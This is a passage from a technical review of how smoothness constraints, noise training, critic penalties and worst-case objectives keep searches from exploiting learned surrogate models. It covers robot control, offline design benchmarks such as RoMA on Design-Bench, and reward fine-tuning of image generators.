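Moore and colleagues use model predictive control on a four-legged robot. At every control step, a planner searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest predicted cost under a learned model of the robot's motion, carries out the first action and plans again. The planner optimizes against a learned model, but that model is not trained on a fixed dataset. Training alternates between collecting simulated trajectories with the current controller and updating the model, so later updates can correct errors that the planner has exploited. The model is frozen only at deployment.

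The robot's true dynamics are steep, because a foot that strikes the ground changes speed almost instantly. Ordinary networks reproduce these jumps and add irregularities of their own. To limit both, each layer $\ell$ has a learned constant $c_\ell$. If the absolute weights in any row of $W_\ell$ add up to more than $c_\ell$, the layer scales that row down. This limits the layer's Lipschitz constant in the maximum norm, and it needs no power iteration. The training loss then includes

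$$\lambda \max\!\left(1,\ \frac{C}{c_{\mathrm{ub}}}\right), \qquad C = \prod_\ell c_\ell,$$

which stops pushing once the product $C$ is within the budget $c_{\mathrm{ub}}$. The product is a valid bound throughout training, but the penalty cannot force it below the budget.

The results depend on how training represents the constants. An earlier method by Liu and colleagues keeps them positive with the softplus function, $c_\ell = \log(1 + e^{\theta_\ell})$, and adjusts $\theta_\ell$. Moore and colleagues use $c_\ell = e^{\theta_\ell}$. With the exponential, a small change in any $\theta_\ell$ changes $\log C$ by the same amount, so the penalty shrinks all the layers' constants in proportion. With softplus, the effect on $\log C$ is 0.72 at $\theta_\ell = 0$ but only 0.10 at $\theta_\ell = 10$, so the penalty most strongly shrinks the constants that are already small. In three toy problems,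 this drove the input layer's constant below 0.03, and the network could barely respond to its input. On a one-dimensional function with jumps, the mean squared error was 0.183 with softplus and 0.0055 with the exponential.

For the robot, a budget of 10,000 worked best. Tighter budgets slowed learning, and looser ones gave models that behaved like ordinary networks. Moore and colleagues describe the product as a conservative limit that may greatly overestimate the true constant, so the model may have been much less steep than 10,000. The next table compares models trained with the same loss, each used with a gradient-based planner that has access to the robot's true state. It gives the average cost over 11-second episodes, with the number of successful trials out of five in brackets.

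| Task | Ordinary network | Ordinary, training stopped early | Smooth network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trot in place | 2.54 (5) | 2.19 (5) | 1.87 (5) |
| Trot forward, 1 m/s | 3.86 (5) | 4.40 (5) | 3.46 (5) |
| Trot left, 1 m/s | 256 (0) | 4.34 (5) | 3.99 (5) |
| Gallop, 1.5 m/s | 53.3 (0) | 23.0 (0) | 15.4 (5) |

The ordinary network predicted the robot's next state most accurately, with an average error of 0.476 against 0.571 for the smooth network. But it was worse for planning than the smooth network and failed completely on the two harder tasks. Early stopping provided part of the smooth network's advantage in planning, but with the early-stopped network the robot fell in two of five trials when it had to trot right instead of left.

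Better gradients are not the whole explanation, because the smooth model also helped a second planner, which samples action sequences and uses no gradients. On the left trot, that planner went from no successes to five, and the cost fell from 207 to 15.7. The comparison between softplus and exponential constants is fairly direct evidence that the limit itself improved planning, since the two versions shared the same data collection, planner and training settings. In networks with about 24 million weights, the softplus version stayed far above its budget for most of training and was effectively unconstrained. During that time it had the lowest prediction error of any model in the comparison, about 0.75 against 0.87, but its control cost was 89.5 against 11.8.

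### Bounded slope and curvature in offline planning

Younger's study is closer to offline optimization because the planner uses a model trained on a fixed dataset. A simulated point robot with two controls has to reach a series of goals without entering hazards. The data contain about 0.88 million transitions for the easier task and 1.15 million for the harder one. A learned encoder turns each observation into 32 numbers, and separate networks predict the next state, the reward, the long-term return and the distance to the nearest hazard. Each network has three layers and a Lipschitz bound of 1.2 or 1.5, or no bound. The bound limits how fast a network's output can change with the 32 numbers and the actions, but it does not constrain the encoder.

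Each iteration of the planner works with a linear approximation of the model around the latest plan, so curvature matters as well as slope. MaxMin has kinks wherever its two inputs are equal, because $\max(a,b) = (a + b + |a-b|)/2$. Younger removes them by putting the rounded absolute value, with its smoothing width $\delta$, in place of $|a-b|$. The curvature then satisfies

$$\beta \le \frac{\sqrt2}{\delta}\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} c_i\right)\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\ \prod_{j \le i} c_j,$$

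where $c_i$ is the cap on layer $i$. The weights are fixed, so the network's gradient can change only through the slopes of its activations. Each of these changes by at most $\sqrt2/\delta$ per unit of the activation's input. That input in turn moves by at most $\prod_{j\le i}c_j$ per unit of the network's input, and the remaining product carries the effect to the output.

For three layers with a total slope bound of 1.5 and $\delta = 0.05$, the formula gives $\beta \le 104$. The linear approximation is then wrong by at most 0.005 for a step of length 0.01 and at most 0.52 for a step of 0.1. The slope bound alone already limits the error to 0.3 for the longer step, so the curvature bound helps only for steps shorter than about 0.06. Planning ahead also multiplies the slope bounds. A model with a bound of 1.5, applied ten times in a row, can magnify a difference between two starting states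 by up to $1.5^{10}$, or about 58.

Bounded models made the search easier. The planner is limited to 40 iterations per step. On the easier task, it ran out on 33–44% of steps with the unbounded model and on 2–29% with the bound of 1.5, depending on how far the robot had to stay from hazards. On the harder task, the ranges were 19–35% and 13–22%. Across both tasks, the planner ran out less often with a bounded model in 18 of 20 comparisons, and the bounds did not reduce the reward the robot earned. However, Younger trained only one model per setting, so some of the difference may be chance variation between training runs.

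Models with a bound of 1.5 still overestimated the return the robot received, by an average of 2.2 to 2.6 for plans of 20 and 30 steps. Younger attributes this to the return network, which was deliberately trained to fit the better outcomes in the data. When the gradient-based planner started from a sampled plan, its plans were no more overestimated than those from planners that only sample. The study thus supports bounding the model to make the search converge, but it gives no evidence that the bound reduces overestimation.

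### A Lipschitz loss on embeddings

*Towards Universal Offline Black-Box Optimization via Learning Language Model Embeddings*, by Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), uses the Lipschitz ratio in a different way. Its method, UniSO, writes designs from many different tasks as text, so that one model can learn from all of them. An encoder turns each text into a vector $z_i$, called an embedding, from which the rest of the model predicts the score. For each task, training adds the loss

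$$\sum_{i<j} \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{|y_i - y_j|}{\|z_i - z_j\|} - L\right),$$

where $L$ is the median of the ratios. Suppose that two designs score 0.2 and 0.8 and have embeddings 0.1 apart. Their ratio is 6. If $L$ is 2, the loss pushes the embeddings apart until the distance between them reaches 0.3.

This loss does not limit the slope of the surrogate. Its ratio uses measured scores rather than the surrogate's predictions, and it covers only pairs of designs in the data. If two nearly identical designs have very different scores, the loss pushes their embeddings apart, which can make the encoder steeper. The full model still has to reproduce the same two scores from the same two designs. The loss also depends on the arbitrary scale of the embeddings, since doubling every embedding halves the loss without changing how the designs are arranged.

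Tan and colleagues tested UniSO on five Design-Bench tasks and four from another benchmark. Their main comparison adds the Lipschitz loss and a contrastive loss, which groups designs from similar tasks, at the same time, so their separate effects can't be determined from it. They built two versions of the model, one that predicts the score as a string of text tokens and one that predicts it as a number. The two losses improved the mean score of the token version on six of the nine tasks and of the numerical version on eight. Among the six methods compared, the average rank improved from 2.67 to 2.22 for the token version and from 4.78 to 4.11 for the numerical one. All six of the token version's gains were smaller than the reported spread of scores on those tasks. The largest change relative to that spread was a drop from $-68.5$ to $-90.1$ on a task where higher is better.

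None of these three studies is a controlled test of plain spectral normalization for offline design. Such a test would train the same Design-Bench surrogate with and without it, run the same search on both, and compare the true scores of the resulting designs. Moore and colleagues tested other methods of control on robots, as did Younger, and the Design-Bench results from Tan and colleagues are for a loss that does not limit the surrogate's slope.

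### Putting the limit on a critic

A slope limit can also help the search without touching the surrogate. Yao, Gardner and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Adversarial Model-Based Optimization via Source Critic Regularization*, train a second network, the critic $c$, to tell the offline data from the candidates that the search proposes. The critic has to make

$$\mathbb{E}_{z' \sim P}[c(z')] - \mathbb{E}_{z \sim Q}[c(z)]$$

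as large as possible, where $P$ is the distribution of the data and $Q$ that of the candidates. Only the critic has a Lipschitz limit, $K$. Without one, it could give hugely different values to a data point and a candidate right next to it. With the limit, the difference can be large only if the candidates are far from the data. Its maximum, divided by $K$, is the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance we would have to move the candidates to turn them into the data.

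The search then maximizes the surrogate's prediction subject to a condition on the best critic $c^*$, namely that a candidate must score at least as high with the critic as the average data point does. In practice, Yao and colleagues turn the condition into a penalty and maximize

$$\hat f(z) - \lambda\Big(\mathbb{E}_{z' \sim P}[c^*(z')] - c^*(z)\Big).$$

If the weight $\lambda$ is too small, the search still reaches designs with unreliable predictions, and if it is too large, the search cannot leave the familiar designs. Adaptive source critic regularization therefore chooses $\lambda$ again as the search proceeds. It tries 200 values of $\lambda$. For each one, it draws random designs and keeps the one where the slopes of the prediction and the penalty most nearly cancel, as they would at an optimum. It then picks the $\lambda$ that gives the best result on the dual problem, a standard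 reformulation of constrained optimization in which the penalty weight is the unknown. The final designs are not guaranteed to satisfy the original condition, because the method relies on random samples and the critic may have a complicated shape.

The critic penalizes drift away from the data, which can continue even when the surrogate's slope is limited. In the example where the surrogate continues to predict $x$ beyond $x = 1$ but the true objective stays at 1, suppose the data are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the candidates all lie beyond 1, and $K = 1$. The best critic is then $c^*(x) = -x$, and the search maximizes $x - \lambda(x - 0.5)$. With $\lambda = 2$, this expression decreases as $x$ grows, so the search turns back toward the data. With $\lambda = 0.5$, it still increases, and the search drifts away as before. The penalty works only if its slope, here $\lambda K$, is greater than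 the slope of the surrogate's false trend.

In the same example, however, applying the condition strictly would allow only $x \le 0.5$ and rule out the better half of the data, at least until the critic is retrained on new candidates. The critic also can't do much about a narrow spike among the data. Across a peak 0.01 wide, a critic with $K = 1$ can change its value by at most 0.01, far too little to offset a false gain of 2 at any moderate $\lambda$. The surrogate keeps its full flexibility, so it can follow a steep true objective, but its spikes also remain.

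Yao and colleagues combined the penalty with Bayesian optimization, a search method that fits a statistical model to the scores seen so far and uses that model's uncertainty to choose the next candidates. Across tasks from several scientific fields, the combination had the best average rank of the methods they compared. Its average rank was 3.8, against 5.5 for the runner-up, when each method could submit one design, and 3.0 against 4.6 when each could submit 128. These averages don't show how large the differences in score were, and they don't separate the critic's contribution from that of Bayesian optimization.

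## Smoothing around the data and along the search path

Capping the surrogate's slope everywhere also restricts it in regions the search never visits. Some methods instead smooth the surrogate only near the data points, or only at the designs the search passes through. The simplest adds random noise to the training inputs.

### Training on noisy inputs

At each training step, the designer adds fresh Gaussian noise $\xi$, with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every coordinate, to each design $x$ and leaves its measured score $y$ unchanged. The surrogate then has to predict about the same score for a whole cloud of designs around $x$. To see what this does to its slope, let $r = \hat f(x) - y$ be the error at the data point, $g$ the input gradient there and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives. For small noise,

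$$\hat f(x+\xi) \approx \hat f(x) + g\cdot\xi + \tfrac12\,\xi^\top H\xi.$$

Subtracting $y$, squaring, and keeping terms up to second order in $\xi$ gives

$$r^2 + 2r\,g\cdot\xi + (g\cdot\xi)^2 + r\,\xi^\top H\xi.$$

The noise averages zero, so the second term disappears on average. Its coordinates are independent with variance $\sigma^2$, so $(g\cdot\xi)^2$ averages $\sigma^2\|g\|^2$, and $\xi^\top H\xi$ averages $\sigma^2$ times the trace of $H$, the sum of the curvatures along the axes. The expected loss is therefore

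$$\mathbb{E}_\xi\big[(\hat f(x+\xi)-y)^2\big] \approx r^2 + \sigma^2\|\nabla_x\hat f(x)\|^2 + \sigma^2\, r\,\mathrm{tr}\,H.$$

The middle term is an input-gradient penalty with weight $\sigma^2$, which noise training applies without computing input gradients. The last term vanishes where the surrogate fits the score exactly. Where the prediction is too low, $r$ is negative and the term favours upward curvature, because higher predictions nearby raise the average prediction over the cloud toward $y$.

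The penalty also flattens slopes that are correct. The expansion is exact for a linear surrogate. If the true objective is $20x$ and the data are the 11 designs at 0, 0.1, ..., 1, the best-fitting slope is 19.5 under noise with $\sigma = 0.05$ and 14.3 with $\sigma = 0.2$.

Larger noise can also reach the narrow spike from the earlier test functions, which a gradient penalty at the data points misses. With $\sigma = 0.05$, about one noisy input in 110 lands on the spike, and training soon removes it, but with $\sigma = 0.01$ fewer than one in a million lands there. The noise has to be roughly as wide as the gaps between data points to remove false peaks in them.

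If the model were flexible enough to minimize the noisy loss perfectly, its prediction at any design $u$ would be a weighted average of the measured scores:

$$\hat f(u) = \frac{\sum_i w_i(u)\,y_i}{\sum_i w_i(u)}, \qquad w_i(u) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|u-x_i\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

Such a surrogate could never predict more than the best score in the data. A real network comes close to this average only where noisy inputs fall, and the loss does not constrain it elsewhere. A search can leave that region quickly. In the 5,126 dimensions of the Hopper task, the cosine of the angle between a random noise vector and any fixed direction is typically about 0.014. Although the noise vector is long, it rarely moves a design more than a few $\sigma$ in the search direction.

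### RoMA's two stages

RoMA, the method of Yu and colleagues, starts with noise training and then continues to smooth the surrogate during the search. The first stage also perturbs the weights. Let $\phi_\ell$ be the weights of layer $\ell$, and let

$$\mathcal B(\phi) = \big\{\tilde\phi : \|\tilde\phi_\ell - \phi_\ell\| \le \varepsilon\,\|\phi_\ell\| \ \text{ for every layer } \ell\big\}$$

be the set of weights within a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the originals, with the norm taken over all the entries in a layer. Pre-training minimizes the worst noisy loss in that set:

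$$\min_\phi\ \max_{\tilde\phi\in\mathcal B(\phi)}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,\xi}\Big[\big(\hat f_{\tilde\phi}(x+\xi)-y\big)^2\Big].$$

RoMA begins each update with 20 small steps that change the weights to raise the loss, scaling back any layer that goes past its limit. It then computes the gradient of the loss at these perturbed weights and uses it to update the original ones. Yu and colleagues based this stage on an earlier method for classifiers that also uses the worst-case input perturbation, but they found training much more stable with random input noise.

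Yu and colleagues set the perturbation size $\varepsilon$ to the largest value at which pre-training is still stable. A designer could follow this rule in practice because it requires no knowledge of the true objective. It gave 0.005 for the three robot tasks and 0.0005 for the other three. Among the five reported settings of $\varepsilon$ and a second constant, $\alpha$, the rule's choice had the highest mean score on three of the six tasks. Mean scores varied little across the settings on Ant, from 462 to 470, but more on Hopper, from 2,088 to 2,467.

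Pre-training smooths the model only around the offline data. RoMA's search takes 300 steps, each moving a coordinate by up to about 0.002 or 0.003, so a coordinate can end as much as 0.6 to 0.9 from where it started. Noise wide enough to cover that distance could blur together designs with very different scores. Yu and colleagues also argue that a network of fixed size, trained on a fixed dataset, cannot be smooth at every input the search might reach. They therefore smooth it again at each step, but only at the current candidate $x_t$:

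$$\phi_t = \arg\min_{\tilde\phi\in\mathcal B(\phi)}\ \big\|\nabla_x\hat f_{\tilde\phi}(x_t)\big\| + \alpha\big(\hat f_{\tilde\phi}(x_t)-\hat f_{\phi_{t-1}}(x_t)\big)^2.$$

The first term shrinks the slope at the candidate, and the second keeps the prediction close to its value before the adjustment. RoMA takes 100 small steps to solve this problem, moves the candidate along the gradient of the adjusted model, and repeats this at the new candidate. In the first adjustment, $\phi_{t-1}$ is the pre-trained weights $\phi$.

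Pre-training lowers the loss for all the weights in the set $\mathcal B(\phi)$, and the second stage always keeps the adjusted weights inside this set. So the adjusted model should still fit the offline data however far the search goes. This guarantee is only approximate, because 20 steps may not find the worst weights in the set.

### What the adjustment changes

Reducing the slope at a candidate does not correct a prediction that is already too high. In the earlier example of drift, the surrogate $\hat f(x) = x$ predicts 3 at $x = 3$, where the true value is 1. Suppose the adjustment replaces the surrogate with $0.9x + 0.3$. The slope falls from 1 to 0.9, but the prediction at the candidate is still 3. A plain gradient step with $\eta = 0.1$ now moves the design by 0.09 instead of 0.1, still in the wrong direction. If the adjustment could remove the slope entirely, the search would stop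 at $x = 3$, where the prediction would still be too high by 2.

The second term even helps preserve the error, since it penalizes any change in the prediction, including a correction. Because the term is squared, it penalizes small changes only slightly. With $\alpha = 1$, the value Yu and colleagues used throughout, if each unit of change in the prediction cut the slope by 0.1, the best compromise would change the prediction by 0.05. The prediction could move up or down, since the objective contains no information about the candidate's true score.

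RoMA's limits on the weights also rule out an adjustment as large as the one in the example. With $\varepsilon = 0.005$, shrinking all three layers of a network by the full 0.5% reduces the slope of a broad trend by only about 1.5%. Concentrating the change on the weights that matter most at the candidate can reduce the slope more, but drift is still hard to flatten within these limits.

Narrow spikes are easier to disturb. If a unit in the network switches on at 0.545, changing its offset by 0.5% moves that point by about 0.003, more than a quarter of the width of a spike 0.01 wide. The adjustment may therefore move a nearby spike enough that the candidate is no longer on its steep side.

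The adjustment mostly affects the direction of the next move, because RoMA moves candidates with Adam, an optimizer that divides each coordinate of the gradient by a running estimate of that coordinate's recent size. Halving the gradient halves the move in plain gradient ascent, but if every gradient in the search shrinks by the same factor, Adam takes almost exactly the same steps. Only a sudden drop in the gradient shortens Adam's moves, and only until the running estimate catches up.

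RoMA has another safeguard, which does not depend on smoothness. The step size at step $t$ is

$$\eta_t = \eta_0\left(1 - \frac{\hat f_{\phi_t}(x_t)-y_0}{N s}\right),$$

where $y_0$ is the starting score, $s$ is the standard deviation of the scores in the offline data, and $N$ is a constant of at least 4. With $N = 4$, the steps are half their original length once the prediction has risen by two standard deviations, and they shrink to zero at four. The rule thus limits how high the predicted score can go, and so limits overestimation even if the surrogate is rough. Yu and colleagues found that it made RoMA more robust, but they do not report results without it, so its share of RoMA's performance is unknown.

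### The original results

Yu and colleagues tested RoMA on six tasks from an early version of Design-Bench. Their surrogates were small, with three layers of width 64 and softplus activations, a smooth version of rectified linear units. The search started from the best designs in the data. The next table gives the best score among 128 designs, averaged over 16 runs, in each task's own units. The goal in GFP is a protein that fluoresces brightly, and Molecule is a drug-activity task.

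| Task | Best in the data | Gradient ascent | RoMA | Best of the six other methods | RoMA's place among seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GFP | 3.152 | 2.894 | 3.357 | 3.408 | 4th |
| Molecule | 6.558 | 6.636 | 6.890 | 6.876 | 1st |
| Superconductor | 73.9 | 89.6 | 103.9 | 127.0 | 3rd |
| Hopper | 1,361.6 | 1,050.8 | 2,466.5 | 2,395.7 | 1st |
| Ant | 108.5 | 399.9 | 468.5 | 399.9 | 1st |
| D'Kitty | 215.9 | 390.7 | 384.3 | 431.6 | 4th |

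The paper claims the best result on four of the six tasks and second place on the others. The four include every task where RoMA's mean is within one standard deviation of the highest mean. On D'Kitty, RoMA barely qualifies, scoring 384.3 against a cutoff of 383.8, and plain gradient ascent also qualifies. By mean score, RoMA is first on three tasks and second on none. Its leads on Molecule and Hopper are much smaller than the spread between runs, so Ant is its only clear win.

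After rescaling each task so that the best design in the data scores 1, RoMA averages 1.705 across the six tasks. NEMO, which retrains its surrogates under different assumed scores for each candidate, is second with 1.687. This lead is small, since the standard error of RoMA's mean on Hopper alone is about 90 points, or roughly 0.01 in the six-task average. RoMA's lead over unprotected gradient ascent, which averages 1.237, is much larger. However, Yu and colleagues took most of the competing scores from earlier papers, so the methods may also have differed in their networks and training.

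RoMA's lead was wider for the median design. Its 50th-percentile scores averaged 1.103, against 0.960 for NEMO and 0.862 for gradient ascent, though the comparison leaves out conservative objective models. The median RoMA design beat the best design in the data on GFP, Ant and D'Kitty. About 30% of its designs did so on Superconductor, and about 4% on Molecule. The median on Hopper was 560, less than half the best score in the data, so the high score there came from a minority of the designs. Gradient ascent had slightly better medians than RoMA on Molecule and D'Kitty.

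Yu and colleagues tested the contribution of each stage on Hopper. Adding the weight perturbation to noise training improved the scores, and adjusting the model during the search improved them again. They also ran the adjustment with only one of its two terms:

| Adjustment objective on Hopper | Best of 128 |
|---|---|
| Both terms | 2,466.5 ± 359.2 |
| Small gradient only | 2,183.4 ± 329.6 |
| Unchanged prediction only | 2,081.9 ± 414.4 |

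The last row is effectively the pre-trained model without any adjustment, because the second term is already zero when the weights are unchanged. The full adjustment adds about 385 points. With 16 runs per version, the standard error of that difference is about 137, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. Shrinking the gradient without holding the prediction fixed adds only about 100 points, which is less than one standard error, so the benefit seems to depend on doing both.

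This evidence comes from one task and includes no version without input noise, so it cannot show how much the noise itself contributes. The reported scores come from the evaluation oracle, and Yu and colleagues do not compare them with the surrogate's predictions for the same designs, so the study does not measure whether RoMA reduced overestimation.

### Later reruns

RoMA did much worse when other researchers ran it on the later version of Design-Bench. Dao and colleagues ran it eight times per task as a baseline for BOSS. Dao, Tran and colleagues (*ROOT*, 2025) ran it eight times on each of four of these tasks. Both studies report the best of 128 designs on the benchmark's normalized scale, which differs from the scale behind the average of 1.705.

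| Task | Best in the data | Gradient ascent (BOSS) | RoMA (BOSS) | Gradient ascent (ROOT) | RoMA (ROOT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.565 | 0.299 | 0.574 | 0.293 | 0.593 |
| D'Kitty | 0.884 | 0.871 | 0.821 | 0.860 | 0.829 |
| Superconductor | 0.400 | 0.506 | 0.490 | – | – |
| TF Bind 8 | 0.439 | 0.980 | 0.665 | 0.985 | 0.665 |
| TF Bind 10 | 0.467 | 0.647 | 0.547 | 0.638 | 0.553 |
| ChEMBL | 0.605 | 0.640 | 0.633 | – | – |

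RoMA beats gradient ascent only on Ant. Dao and colleagues found the same pattern in a third rerun, done for the IGNITE paper with 16 runs per task. RoMA scored 0.569 to gradient ascent's 0.303 on Ant, and 0.665 to its 0.980 on TF Bind 8. In the ROOT comparison, RoMA has the worst average rank of all 22 methods. The three papers share several authors, so they are not three independent checks.

Even the result on Ant is modest. RoMA's score of 0.574 is practically the same as that of the best design in the data, so its search avoided the damage gradient ascent does on this task but found little improvement. Lyu and colleagues report scores of up to 0.958 on Ant for recent methods. The task also seems to have changed since 2021. Gradient ascent scored nearly four times as high as the best design in the data then, but scores only about half as high as the best design in the later version.

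The reruns do not cover Hopper, the only task on which Yu and colleagues tested RoMA's components separately. The IGNITE paper leaves out Hopper, ChEMBL and Superconductor because earlier work had found their oracles noisy and inaccurate.

RoMA's score on TF Bind 8 is suspicious because all three papers report 0.665 with zero spread, while surrogates trained from different random starts would normally lead to different designs. Dao and colleagues also combined RoMA with BOSS and with IGNITE, which both change how the surrogate is trained, and the score was still exactly 0.665. This suggests that something other than the surrogate limits the score.

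One candidate is the autoencoder that RoMA uses for discrete designs. It represents each design as a vector of 32 numbers, and its decoder picks the most likely base at each position, so many vectors can decode to the same sequence. If the decoder produces only a few sequences in the region the search covers, every run could end with the same best design, however good the surrogate is.

But the encoding cannot fully explain RoMA's low scores. RoMA used it on Molecule in 2021 and had the highest mean. RoMA also trails gradient ascent on D'Kitty and Superconductor, which need no encoding, although the gaps are small. The 2021 study also didn't include either TF Bind task, so there were no published settings to use in the reruns. A direct test would run plain gradient ascent in RoMA's encoded space. If the score also stopped at 0.665, the encoding would be at fault, and if it reached 0.98, the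 smoothing or the step-size rule would be.

Results for another smooth surrogate suggest that smoothing itself may be part of the problem. In the ROOT study, Dao and colleagues also ran gradient ascent on a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts similar scores for nearby designs. It scored 0.948 on Ant, compared with 0.293 for gradient ascent on a neural network, but only 0.770 on TF Bind 8, where the neural network scored 0.985. RoMA showed the same pattern. Smoothness may not explain all of the gain on Ant, however. Far from the data, the Gaussian process's predictions return to a fixed average, so it also counteracts drift, which RoMA's adjustment does not.

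## Smoothing the search instead of the model

RoMA changes the surrogate's weights at every candidate. A designer can instead leave the surrogate unchanged and search for a broad maximum, a design whose neighbours also have high predictions, rather than the single highest prediction.

### Worst-case and averaged objectives

One way to do this is to score each design by the lowest prediction within a distance $r$ of it:

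$$\hat f_{\min}(x) = \min_{\|\delta\| \le r} \hat f(x+\delta).$$

Another is to use the average prediction under Gaussian noise $\xi$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every coordinate:

$$\hat f_{\mathrm{avg}}(x) = \mathbb{E}_\xi\big[\hat f(x+\xi)\big].$$

Suppose a surrogate predicts zero everywhere except on two triangular peaks. One is the earlier spike at $x = 0.55$, 2 units high and 0.01 wide, and the other is a hill at $x = 2$, 1 unit high and 2 wide. The next table gives both objectives at the top of each peak.

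| $r$ or $\sigma$ | Worst case, spike | Worst case, hill | Average, spike | Average, hill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 1.60 | 0.999 | 1.68 | 0.999 |
| 0.003 | 0.80 | 0.997 | 1.09 | 0.998 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.39 | 0.99 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.96 |

The worst-case objective switches from the spike to the hill at $r \approx 0.0025$, and the average switches at $\sigma \approx 0.0034$. Both radii are well below the width of the spike. As $r$ grows further, the hill's worst case also shrinks, reaching zero at $r = 1$.

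False dips affect the two objectives differently. Suppose the surrogate also has a dip 0.01 wide at the top of the hill, where its prediction falls to zero. With $r = 0.1$, the worst-case objective rules out every design within about 0.1 of the dip, so the best design lies at the edge of that band. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the dip lowers the average at the top by only 0.02, and the top remains the best design.

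Neither objective stops the search from drifting in a direction where the surrogate's predictions rise linearly. If the surrogate predicts $x$ at each point $x$, averaging leaves the predictions unchanged and taking the worst case lowers them all by $r$, so both objectives still favor larger $x$.

### Computing them in high dimension

The exact minimum over a ball is hard to find, because a neural network can have many local minima there. The usual shortcut takes one step of length $r$ straight down the gradient:

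$$\hat f_{\min}(x) \approx \hat f\!\left(x - r\,\frac{\nabla \hat f(x)}{\|\nabla \hat f(x)\|}\right) \approx \hat f(x) - r\,\|\nabla \hat f(x)\|.$$

Each step of the search then needs two input gradients instead of one, regardless of the dimension. Sharpness-aware minimization uses the same shortcut on a model's weights. But a single step can miss the lowest point if the surrogate curves inside the ball, and the gradient is zero at the exact top of a smooth peak, so it gives no direction there. A known Lipschitz constant $K$ provides a guaranteed lower bound, $\hat f(x) - Kr$, but subtracting the same $Kr$ from every design's score leaves their ranking unchanged.

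To estimate the average, the search samples noisy copies of the design and averages their predictions. For a direction to move in, it can average their input gradients. Methods that cannot compute gradients use the predictions alone:

$$\nabla \hat f_{\mathrm{avg}}(x) \approx \frac{1}{N\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^N \xi_i\,\big(\hat f(x+\xi_i) - \hat f(x)\big).$$

On a linear surrogate in $d$ dimensions, the mean squared error of this estimate is $(d+1)/N$ times the squared length of the true gradient. With 100 samples in the 5,126 dimensions of the Hopper task, the typical error is about seven times as long as the gradient. An offline designer can avoid this error by using the surrogate's input gradients.

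In high dimension, the same error can also affect the two objectives very differently. The earlier surrogate's error has a slope of 0.01 along each of 5,000 coordinates. A worst-case step of length 7 lowers its prediction by about 5. Gaussian noise of the same typical length, with $\sigma = 0.1$, changes the prediction by only about 0.07 in either direction, and by zero on average. Averaging therefore gives little protection against many small errors that add up along one direction, as they do in adversarial examples.

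*Sharpness-Aware Black-Box Optimization* (Ye, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) combines the two objectives for functions that a search can query but not differentiate. Its method, SABO, maintains a Gaussian distribution over solutions. Each iteration draws $N$ samples to find a nearby distribution with a worse average, then draws $N$ more from that distribution to update the original one. Two distributions are nearby if their Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much they differ, is small. The computation per iteration grows in proportion to $Nd$.

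Ye and colleagues used SABO to tune a language model's prompt, written as a vector of 200, 500 or 1,000 numbers, on six language tasks. SABO had the highest mean test score in all 18 comparisons with four other methods. Its margins over the runner-up ranged from 0.1 to 2.1 points, with three runs per method. It also had an advantage in tuning, because its settings were chosen from 16 combinations, while those of INGO, a similar method without the worst-case step, were chosen from four. The experiments measure how well a solution carries over from training data to test data when the search can query its objective freely, so they do not cover the offline setting.

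### Two reasons for wanting a broad maximum

A designer may want a broad maximum because manufacturing is inexact. If a workshop cuts a robot's limb to within a millimetre, the finished robot will differ slightly from the design, and its true score should still be high. This reason concerns the true objective, so it would apply even if the surrogate were perfect. The workshop's tolerance determines $r$.

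*Adversarially Robust Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Bogunovic, Jegelka and colleagues, 2018) studies this problem when the search can still take measurements. It requires the returned design to score well even after an adversary perturbs it, and shows that standard Gaussian-process methods do not guarantee this. Its algorithm, StableOpt, chooses measurements to find such a design. *Value-at-Risk Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2021) requires only that most finished copies score well. It maximizes a low quantile of the score, such as the value that 95% of copies exceed, and this objective approaches StableOpt's worst case as the quantile level goes to zero.

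The other reason to smooth the search is distrust of the surrogate. The designer may be able to make the design exactly, as is usually true of a DNA sequence, but suspects that a narrow peak in the predictions is an error. This suspicion is justified only if the true objective has few peaks that narrow. The radius $r$ should match the width of the surrogate's errors rather than a manufacturing tolerance, but the designer does not know that width.

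The two reasons for smoothing the search, tolerating manufacturing error and avoiding false maxima, can lead to opposite decisions. If the true objective has a real but narrow peak, a designer who can't manufacture precisely should avoid it, while one who can manufacture exactly should choose it. A search with a fixed $r$ rejects the peak in both cases. Experiments should therefore match the reason for smoothing. Testing tolerance requires measuring perturbed copies of the chosen design, but testing whether the search avoids false maxima requires measuring only the design itself.

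### Worst-case rewards for image generators

Most recent experiments on broad maxima come from reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of outputs from a generative model, and a reward model learns to predict which they prefer. Training then adjusts the generative model to raise the predicted reward. The reward model is the surrogate for the true objective, human preference. Reward hacking occurs when the predicted reward rises but the outputs do not improve.

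*Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (Kim and Sim, 2026) applies the worst-case objective to image generators. The method leaves the reward model unchanged and trains the generator on the lowest reward near each image, using the one-step shortcut. The full version also perturbs the generator's weights in the direction that lowers the reward.

To see whether sharp rewards are less reliable, Kim and Sim tracked one training run in which the generator maximized the HPSv2 reward. They measured sharpness as how far the reward fell within a small ball around each image, and used two other reward models, PickScore and ImageReward, as stand-ins for human preference. Sharpness had a correlation of $-0.80$ with PickScore and $-0.67$ with ImageReward. However, anything that changes steadily during training would correlate with both scores, so this does not show that sharpness caused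 them to decline.

The worst-case objective helped most where ordinary training had gone wrong. Ordinary training with a method called AlignProp raised HPSv2.1 from 23.57 to 24.93 on one set of prompts but lowered PickScore from 20.55 to 20.21, a mild case of reward hacking. Adding the perturbations raised PickScore to 21.53 and HPSv2.1 to 32.02. A method that only prevented exploitation should have lowered HPSv2.1 or left it unchanged, so some of the improvement probably came from easier optimization. With DRTune, a stronger training method, the perturbations raised PickScore on the same prompts by only 0.01. Kim and Sim also asked 17 people to compare images, but consider that study too small for definite conclusions.

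### Steering a language model toward flat regions

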